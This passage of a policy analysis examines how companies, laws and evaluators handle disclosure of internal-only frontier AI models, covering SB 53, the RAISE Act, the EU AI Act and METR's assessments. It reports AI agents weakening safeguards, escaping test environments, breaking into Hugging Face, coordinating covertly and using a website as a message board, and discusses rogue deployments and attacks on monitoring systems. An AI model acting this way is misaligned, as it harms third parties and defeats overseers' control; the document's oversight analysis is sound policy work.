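The dollar figures value the AI at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so they rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if the researchers get no more work done. The success rates cover whatever models researchers were using, released or not, so they are weak evidence of how far ahead the internal models are.

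OpenAI's interviews with its staff may reveal more than its percentages. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they were right, AI had begun to contribute ideas to the next model as well as code. The same researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop", and interviews cannot show how much those insights improved the model.

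Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and Anthropic weights each task by the human time it takes. Claude provides some of the ratings. Because the companies measure different things, readers cannot tell from 26% and 46% which one has automated more of its research. A common definition would probably help the public more than a third set of figures.

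### Mathematical proofs as disclosure

A proof is an unusual disclosure because experts can check it without access to the model. OpenAI published formal, computer-checkable versions of many of its October proofs, along with summaries of the model's reasoning. It also kept a public record of corrections. The day after publication, it withdrew three of the 722 papers because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. Readers know about the withdrawals because both the arguments and the corrections were public.

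The proofs of autumn 2026 are less informative about how reliably the internal models behind them work. A published proof shows that a model can solve a problem, but not how many attempts failed or how much computing power the success took. A model that solved 700 problems out of 1,000 would be much more reliable than one that solved 700 out of 100,000, but the published papers could look the same.

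Published mathematical results reveal little about the risks of an unreleased model. Two weeks after one set of results appeared, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI, which nobody could have predicted from the theorems.

Proofs also do not show whether a company uses the model to build its successors. A model that can do original mathematics could plausibly help design better training methods. But a proof has a clear test of success, while much AI research consists of deciding which experiments are worth running. OpenAI's researchers found agents weakest at that kind of judgment. The interviews about GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence on this point than any of the 722 papers.

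### Transparency indexes

Outside researchers have graded AI companies' openness since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40, down from 58 in the previous edition. IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest. The average may have fallen partly because the team raised the standard for several indicators and assessed some companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

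The index is of little use to someone worried about internal models, because it grades each company on a flagship model already on the market, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 or Anthropic's Claude 4. A company could describe its public model perfectly while running a much stronger one that it had never mentioned. IBM ranked first, but it may have less to hide than some of the companies ranked below it.

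Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, also reviewed 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers what companies publish about the effects of their models after release. The report warns that, under voluntary commitments and new laws, companies increasingly share information privately. That may be enough for a regulator, but it does not inform public concern.

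Neither project grades what companies disclose about internal deployment. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest, but they assess the arguments of only one company and give no score for comparing it with other companies.

### Testing what companies choose to report

The central weakness of all these documents is that companies choose what goes into them. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls this the key step for making promises about the pace of AI development verifiable. He in effect concedes the weakness, since evaluators would not need inside access if published reports were enough.

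Companies have some good reasons to leave things out. METR accepted in its January 2025 essay that transparency can conflict with security, and that keeping a model's existence secret makes it slightly harder to steal. Anthropic removed from the November assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the details could help other AI developers move faster. This may well be true, but readers have to trust Anthropic on it. METR added that it could not clearly describe some of the removals without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

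Anthropic's account of the missing biological filters is probably accurate, since the company had nothing to gain by inventing something so embarrassing. The admission makes the report more credible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic reported its worst problem.

Even so, outsiders can test an argument once it is published. In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk from automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the company's models had become too good for most of its tests. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey was small, its questions were crude, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

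The August report got a more favorable review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold and decides when a model has reached it, and had updated it since the previous report. METR had seen a private version of the report and other unpublished data, so an ordinary reader could not have made the same check.

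Outsiders can check some of a company's claims using only the figures it publishes. Anthropic reported that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive, and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that this means a gain of about 40 times. Its author guessed that people working five times as fast would be enough to double progress, and thought the AI Futures Project's model would put the figure at about eight. If either number is roughly right, Anthropic overstated its productivity gain or was much closer to doubling the pace of progress than it believed. Outsiders can't tell which from the published figures, but they can ask the company about the discrepancy.

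Journalists can use the reports in the same way. The Next Web learned of the missing filters from a section on biological weapons, after the news of Anthropic's unreleased model had attracted attention elsewhere. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, *Fortune*, 2026) presents OpenAI's September figures alongside an essay in which the company's chief scientist called for a slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

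Regulators can also compare a company's public statements with its internal records. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments, according to EconoTimes. If the case reaches discovery, the state's lawyers can check OpenAI's published accounts against its logs. But a company that expects this may publish less.

A company that publishes voluntarily can stop. In September, OpenAI argued that it and its competitors should be required to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and promised to continue publishing its own even without such a rule. In November it again proposed that AI companies publish these measurements, but gave no date for its next update. If no update appears, outsiders will not know whether the figures had become alarming or the company had lost interest in collecting them.

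## Which laws reach models used only inside a company

A legal duty to report does not depend on a company's goodwill, but it helps with internal models only if it applies before release. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act explicitly mention internal use. The European Union's AI Act does not, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to such use. None of the three requires a company to tell the public what an unreleased model can do.

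Kwon and Casper compared these laws in January 2026. The table mostly follows their reading and adds the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Duty | What triggers it | Who gets the information | Deadline | Does it cover a model that is never released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: detailed report on a model | Placing a high-risk general-purpose model on the EU market | The EU's AI Office | At release | Only if internal use counts as placing it on the market |
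| EU: serious incident report | A serious incident involving a covered model | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | Disputed |
| California: transparency report | Making a new frontier model available to a third party | The public | At release | No |
| California: internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | Yes |
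| California: incident report | A "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, if the incident meets the definition |
| New York: registration | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Beforehand, with renewal every two years | It identifies the company but not its models |
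| New York: internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same office, in confidence | Every three months | Yes, if the model has a link to New York |
| New York: incident report | A "critical safety incident" | The same office | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, if the incident meets the definition |

### California

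SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. As signed, the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish this report for a model it uses only internally.

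A company must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover internal use, including the possibility that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review its assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of what it concluded about internal use.

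These rules apply even if the company never sells the model, which weakens the argument's fourth premise, that the means of restraining companies depend on a model's release. They do much less to inform the public. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests and contain the company's conclusions without the test data behind them. Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York has an independent way to check a summary against what happens inside the company.

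California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own published framework. A company that promises to review every model before staff use it could therefore face a penalty for skipping the review. But the company writes the framework and can make its promises vague enough that they are hard to break. A million dollars is also very little to a company that spends billions on computing power.

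Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, the first big test of SB 53's rule on incidents, fell outside the law. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, calls this a mistake. The hack was probably excluded because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model, or having one stolen, counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did get around its controls, but for that to count, OpenAI would first have had to conclude that its own model had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

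A month after the break-in became public, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

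### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so no company has had to file anything under it yet. Its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's.

New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The shorter deadline would have made no difference in July, because the company did not know then what its model had done.

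Registration is the more useful addition. A large developer has to identify itself to the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there, even if it has never released one. California has no such register, so officials have to work out which companies its law covers. That is easy for well-known companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but harder for a start-up that has announced no product.

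The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A company could try to avoid it by keeping a model away from staff and computers in the state, which is much easier for an internal model than for one that customers can use from anywhere. Illinois has also enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of state laws.

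### The European Union

The AI Act grew out of European product-safety law, and its scope depends on two terms from that field. A company places a product "on the market" when it first makes it available in the EU. It puts an AI system "into service" when it supplies it for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union". An AI system is a model together with the software and tools that let people use it.

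The Act most directly reaches internal models through the phrase "own use". A company that gives an unreleased coding agent to staff in its Paris office has arguably put a system into service, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The paper also suggests that internal use could count as placing a system on the market. The Act defines making a product available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. An EU regulation on deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity, and courts could read the AI Act the same way. A third provision covers systems whose output people use in the EU, wherever the system runs.

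Even when the Act covers an internal system, its heaviest duties for systems apply to sensitive uses such as hiring, and writing code for AI researchers is not on that list. The duties that matter here apply to models. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. It applies the Article 55 duties to models that a company places on the market, and it does not mention putting a model into service.

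Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, narrows this difference. If a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models that do real work, because a company has to connect a model to tools and computers before the model is useful. But the recital exempts models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

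A company could argue that research on next year's model is not essential to its current products, though an AI company that stopped developing new models would soon have nothing to sell. No court has settled the question. The Commission's guidelines list some internal processes as examples of placing a model on the market, so the Commission does not think that keeping a model inside the company always avoids the Act.

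If the Act does apply, the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. But the AI Office gets less information about an internal model than about a released one. The company must submit the detailed report, with test results and a description of the model's abilities, when it places the model on the market. Before that, officials mainly receive the company's general safety framework, which describes its procedures.

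The report on a released model can still reveal something about internal ones. The signatory must describe how it has used the model to develop or test other models, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The AI Office could learn from the report on a routine release that an unreleased model was helping to build the next one. The report is confidential, so the public would not learn this from it.

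### One invented model and three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws. Suppose a company retrains a model called Kestrel every week, uses it only to plan and run AI experiments, and does not intend to release it.

The first gap is unclear scope. In California, the company has to review Kestrel's risks before using it "extensively", but the law does not define that word. The company can count users, hours of use, or the share of its experiments that Kestrel designs, and choose whichever measure makes its use look small. In the EU, the company could accurately call Kestrel a research project, even though it is also a working part of the business, as its opponents could point out.

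Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on its work or lets it control important computers. Kestrel would clearly qualify, but regulators would depend on the company to tell them how it uses the model. The alternative is a numerical limit, such as the total computing power spent on running the model. That would be easier to check and harder to evade, but a heavily used model that corrects spelling could exceed the limit while a dangerous model stayed below it.

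The second gap is that companies assess a model at particular times while the model keeps changing. Kestrel goes through 13 versions between one quarterly summary and the next. SB 53 leaves the company to decide when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Suppose that the company sets the limit at a 5% improvement on an internal test, and that each weekly version scores 2% better than the last. After *n* weeks, Kestrel's score has grown by a factor of

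**G = 1.02^*n***

Kestrel's score reaches 1.29 times its starting value after a quarter and 2.8 times after a year. If the company compares each version with the one before, no change exceeds 5%, and the score can nearly triple without triggering a disclosure. If the company compares each version with the last one it disclosed, the change exceeds the limit by the third week. Regulators could therefore close much of this gap by specifying which earlier version to use for the comparison.

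At METR's latest estimated pace of progress, a company's best model would be able to handle tasks about 1.8 times as long from one quarterly summary to the next.

Under the EU's Code, events as well as dates can trigger a fresh assessment, such as giving Kestrel new tools or more computing power while it works. But the company must update the model's safety case only if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that changes have materially undermined it, and a company that makes one small change a week may never conclude that they have.

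The third gap is that regulators have to know about a system before they can ask about it. The AI Office can demand documents, but officials who have never heard of Kestrel will not know to request its test results. New York's register would show that the company builds frontier models, but would not list Kestrel. California's summaries come closest to solving this, since the company must send them without being asked. But the company could describe the risk from "internal research systems" in general without disclosing that one of them was far stronger than the rest.

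Incident reports would not fill this gap, because Kestrel might never cause an incident.

### The Hugging Face break-in under EU law

OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and in this respect the model resembles Kestrel. In August, Constantin (2026) warned in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules might not apply to the model.

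The Act has several provisions on research, though the debate often treats them as a single "research exemption". Article 2(6) excludes models and systems "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". This probably does not help OpenAI. Kwon and Casper read it as protecting tools built for science, such as models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the results. They do not think a commercial company's work on its next product qualifies.

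Article 2(8) is a better defence because it excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The agents escaped during a test, and only a few OpenAI staff had used the prototype. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI called this model a research prototype. Lawyers who think the Act does not cover such tests therefore have a strong argument.

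Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. Applying it to OpenAI's test would stretch the wording, because OpenAI intended to test the agents in isolation, even though they ended up attacking a real company over the internet.

Investigating the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more promising. Sol was already on sale, so the duties in Article 55 applied to it, and those duties still apply when a provider uses a released model in its own tests. The Commission could investigate how OpenAI assessed the risk of running Sol with safeguards switched off, and it would not first have to show that the Act covers the prototype.

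The prototype might also count as a version of a covered model. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. If OpenAI made the prototype from the same pretrained network as Sol, the prototype might not legally be a separate, unreleased model. Outsiders know that the two were about the same size but not whether they shared a pretraining run, though the AI Office could ask OpenAI.

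Specialists disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, so the disagreement has had no practical effect so far. It would matter a great deal if the next break-in involved only an unreleased model and its developer preferred not to report it.

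### What the Commission has asked

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

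OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent its own requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That question concerns internal testing, so the Commission was already looking beyond released products.

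The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This question is especially relevant to internal models, because a company will usually encounter the problem in those models first.

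*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. The Commission said publicly only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

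A formal case would test whether the Act restrains internal work, and losing could be expensive for the company. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales, which would be almost $2 billion for a company with sales of $65 billion. It can also restrict the company's products in the EU, so a company with popular public models has a lot to lose even when the case concerns an internal model. These penalties would have much less force against a company that had stopped selling AI or had never sold it.

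### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee can tell a regulator about Kestrel even when the company does not. Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations, so whistleblower protections are important.

SB 53 bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

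Those limits exclude many people likely to notice a hidden model. An engineer who trains it, a manager who assigns computing power to it or an accountant who pays for its electricity may have no responsibility for safety incidents. Other California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but a dangerous internal model is not necessarily illegal.

SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to certain people, mainly the state attorney general, federal authorities and managers who can deal with the problem. It does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. The employees who described unreleased models to Mills in November lacked this protection, though they informed the public far more than a confidential report would have.

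New York's law has no equivalent provisions. In the EU, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, and since August the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. This protection helps most if the company has staff in Europe. A researcher in San Francisco could use the tool, but would still depend mainly on American law if the company retaliated.

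### Whether the reports work

There is little public evidence yet that confidential reports have made any internal model safer. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual summary of incidents until January 2027, and the summary will be anonymous and combine information from different companies. Readers may learn how many reports the state received, but not which companies sent them or whether a stronger model was involved. The attorney general will publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports. No whistleblower is yet publicly known to have used the new protections.

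California's November lawsuit against OpenAI shows that the state can act on internal testing. But the state sued four months after the Hugging Face break-in was reported in the news, so the lawsuit is not evidence that confidential reports warn the state early.

The European record is a little clearer. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* described three cases in which OpenAI's agents had used or attacked other people's systems. OpenAI formally reported one of them, the break-in at Hugging Face. It filed no report on an incident at RubyGems, a public software library, or on its agents' use of a German-language website as a message board.

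OpenAI may not have broken the law by leaving these out. The Act requires reports only of "serious incidents", and Euractiv notes that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI maintained that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had looked for security flaws to exploit. But the company that caused an incident makes the first judgement of how serious it was, and the AI Office can question that judgement only if it hears about the incident some other way.

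Independent security researchers made the RubyGems incident public in September, about four months after it happened. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour and announced a new internal process for reporting such cases faster. It had been legally required to report serious incidents all along, but publicity seems to have been at least part of the reason it acted. The Commission also relied partly on pressure when it warned the industry earlier that month to take incident reports seriously.

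Fear of legal consequences may discourage some companies from reporting. The Commission tries to reduce this fear with a reporting template that makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. But a report can still lead officials to ask difficult questions. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in and now faces a possible investigation, which another company might avoid by keeping a similar incident secret.

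In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Checking these claims would take many more specialists than the AI Office had before its powers took effect, when about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández.

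## What government testers and outside evaluators get to see

Under the laws in California, New York and the EU, officials mostly get reports that companies write about themselves. A few outsiders get to use the models. Government institutes test some models shortly before release. METR has examined the strongest internal models of four companies and now has staff working inside Anthropic. But the companies decide who gets access, and much of what these testers learn stays confidential.

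| Arrangement | Who gets access | To which models | When and for how long | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing agreements | UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Mostly models close to release | About three to eight days in recent known cases | Mostly the company, in its system card, though the institutes publish some of their own work |
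| Executive Order 14409 | US federal agencies | Models a developer plans to release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | The government, which keeps the framework confidential |
| Pre-release tests by METR | METR | Models close to release | Ten business days for Mythos 5.1 | METR drafts the summary, and Anthropic can edit it |
| Frontier Risk Report | METR | The best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | METR, but each company approves any private information about itself |
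| Embedded evaluators | Six METR staff | Anthropic's models and internal systems | Continuing since October 2026 | METR, but Anthropic can remove confidential information |

### A week with a new model

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models. They depend on voluntary agreements with the companies for access. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

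Companies often reveal in a system card that an institute tested a model, but less often say how long the institute had to test it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures. Claude did most of the research and miclchen checked only some of it. Many tests are missing because nobody disclosed their length. The table adds METR's test of Mythos 5.1.

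| Model | Tester | Length of access or testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
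| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most such tests. None of the recent tests in the table lasted nearly that long. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

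Testers with little time have to rely on the company. For Mythos 5.1, METR worked mainly from information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran only a few tests of its own. Testers may also receive an early version of a model that differs from the one the public gets.

A company can show officials a model it does not plan to sell widely, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But companies usually arrange these tests because a release is approaching. A company with no release planned has no launch date or system card to prepare for, so it has little reason to invite testers.

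### The 30-day window

Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, gives officials more time to examine some models. Agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency are to develop classified tests that identify models with notable hacking abilities. If a developer joins the voluntary scheme, officials can examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft called for 90 days. PPC Land reports that Trump was due to sign that version in late May but delayed after the industry and his former AI adviser David Sacks objected.

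Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order, according to Newsday. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He presumably meant President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

Biden's and Trump's orders both let the government see powerful models before the public does, which is why PPC Land considers their logic identical, but they treat internal-only models very differently. Biden's order required companies to report on their largest training runs and share safety test results, whether or not they planned a release. Trump's order gives officials access only when a release is coming.

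Suppose a company starts using a model internally *D* days before it plans to release it, and officials get access *w* days before release. If *D* is larger than *w*, the company uses the model without official testers for

***D* − *w* days**

If *D* is 120 days, officials would wait 90 days under the signed order and 30 under the earlier draft. The order would have worked much better for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave that model to selected organisations little more than a month after its staff began using it, so officials could have had it almost from the start. But Anthropic never planned to release Model 2, so *D* is undefined and the 30-day period would never have begun.

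The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". Under the order, developers and officials can decide together whether "model(s) under development" are strong enough to be covered by the scheme, but the institute finds it unclear whether officials could test a model at that stage. Its best example is Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, so according to the institute the US government cannot see what the company is doing.

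The institute worries most about national security. If a foreign government stole an undisclosed model, its hackers would have better tools than the officials who defend American networks. The institute makes this criticism even though it generally supports the administration's policies. It overstates the case when it describes undisclosed models as entirely unknown to the government. Anthropic described Model 2 in a public report in August, and officials may hear about others informally, but they learn only what a company or its staff choose to tell them.

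The June export controls on Anthropic affected internal use by barring the company's foreign employees from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. But the government acted after a demonstration that users could get around the models' safeguards, and an internal model has no outside users to find such a problem.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. Separately from the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

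If Lawfare is right, companies now have good reason to cooperate with a scheme that is officially voluntary. But a licence to release a model gives federal officials no control over models that stay inside the company. It might encourage a company to keep its strongest model internal to avoid a dispute with those officials.

Outsiders know little about how the scheme works. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a September letter from advocacy groups, urged Trump to publish the framework. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The public therefore cannot find out which models officials have examined, or what happens when a model does badly.

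### Internal models at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the best example so far of outsiders examining unreleased models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving.

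METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means (what harmful things they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt would get past the company's safeguards). It combined its own tests with the companies' information, public research and the results of the three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring.

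METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected them to get much better at this within months.

Events soon gave that warning some support. About a week after METR published the report, OpenAI staff saw the first signs of the trouble that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Agents were coordinating in ways OpenAI had not authorised and did not fully understand. This was not quite the case METR had in mind, because the agents were working on tests that OpenAI had set them.

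METR's assessment ended in mid-March, so it could not have caught this. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. The main advantage of such exercises over pre-release tests is that they can cover models a company never releases, because they follow a schedule rather than product launches.

The companies had less control over the report than they had in some of METR's earlier work. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public version. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

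Any company could have dropped out before approving the release of its information, without METR telling the public, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. The companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice.

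METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. A reader commented below the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

METR stands by its conclusions, and few organisations describe their own compromises so openly. The report is good evidence about the industry as a whole, but it is much less useful to a customer, investor or prosecutor who wants to know which company is the most careless. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies firmly to account. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, published by the advocacy newsletter secureainow, used the findings to argue that Congress should require outside evaluation.

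### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access, so that they would not miss what happens after a single assessment ends. He wants every frontier company to do the same, but Anthropic committed without waiting for the others. These embedded evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and how the finished models behave. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

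METR's team had started work by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). When Anthropic removed evidence from the November assessment of its research, METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had removed something, and to say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and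 could not discuss.

This right helps protect the public. If METR concluded that a secret model was dangerous, Anthropic could remove the reasons but would have trouble hiding the conclusion. Nobody outside could check whether the conclusion was justified, though. Even people with full access may not know, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

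Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting firm, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat (EconoTimes).

OpenAI has allowed a shorter visit. METR's *Updates* describe how one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. Their results, published in October, included several new weaknesses. This inspection was more practical than reading a safety report because it tested whether the safeguards worked.

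In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles he wants future laws to include. For now, Anthropic admits these evaluators voluntarily.

### What six companies promised the White House

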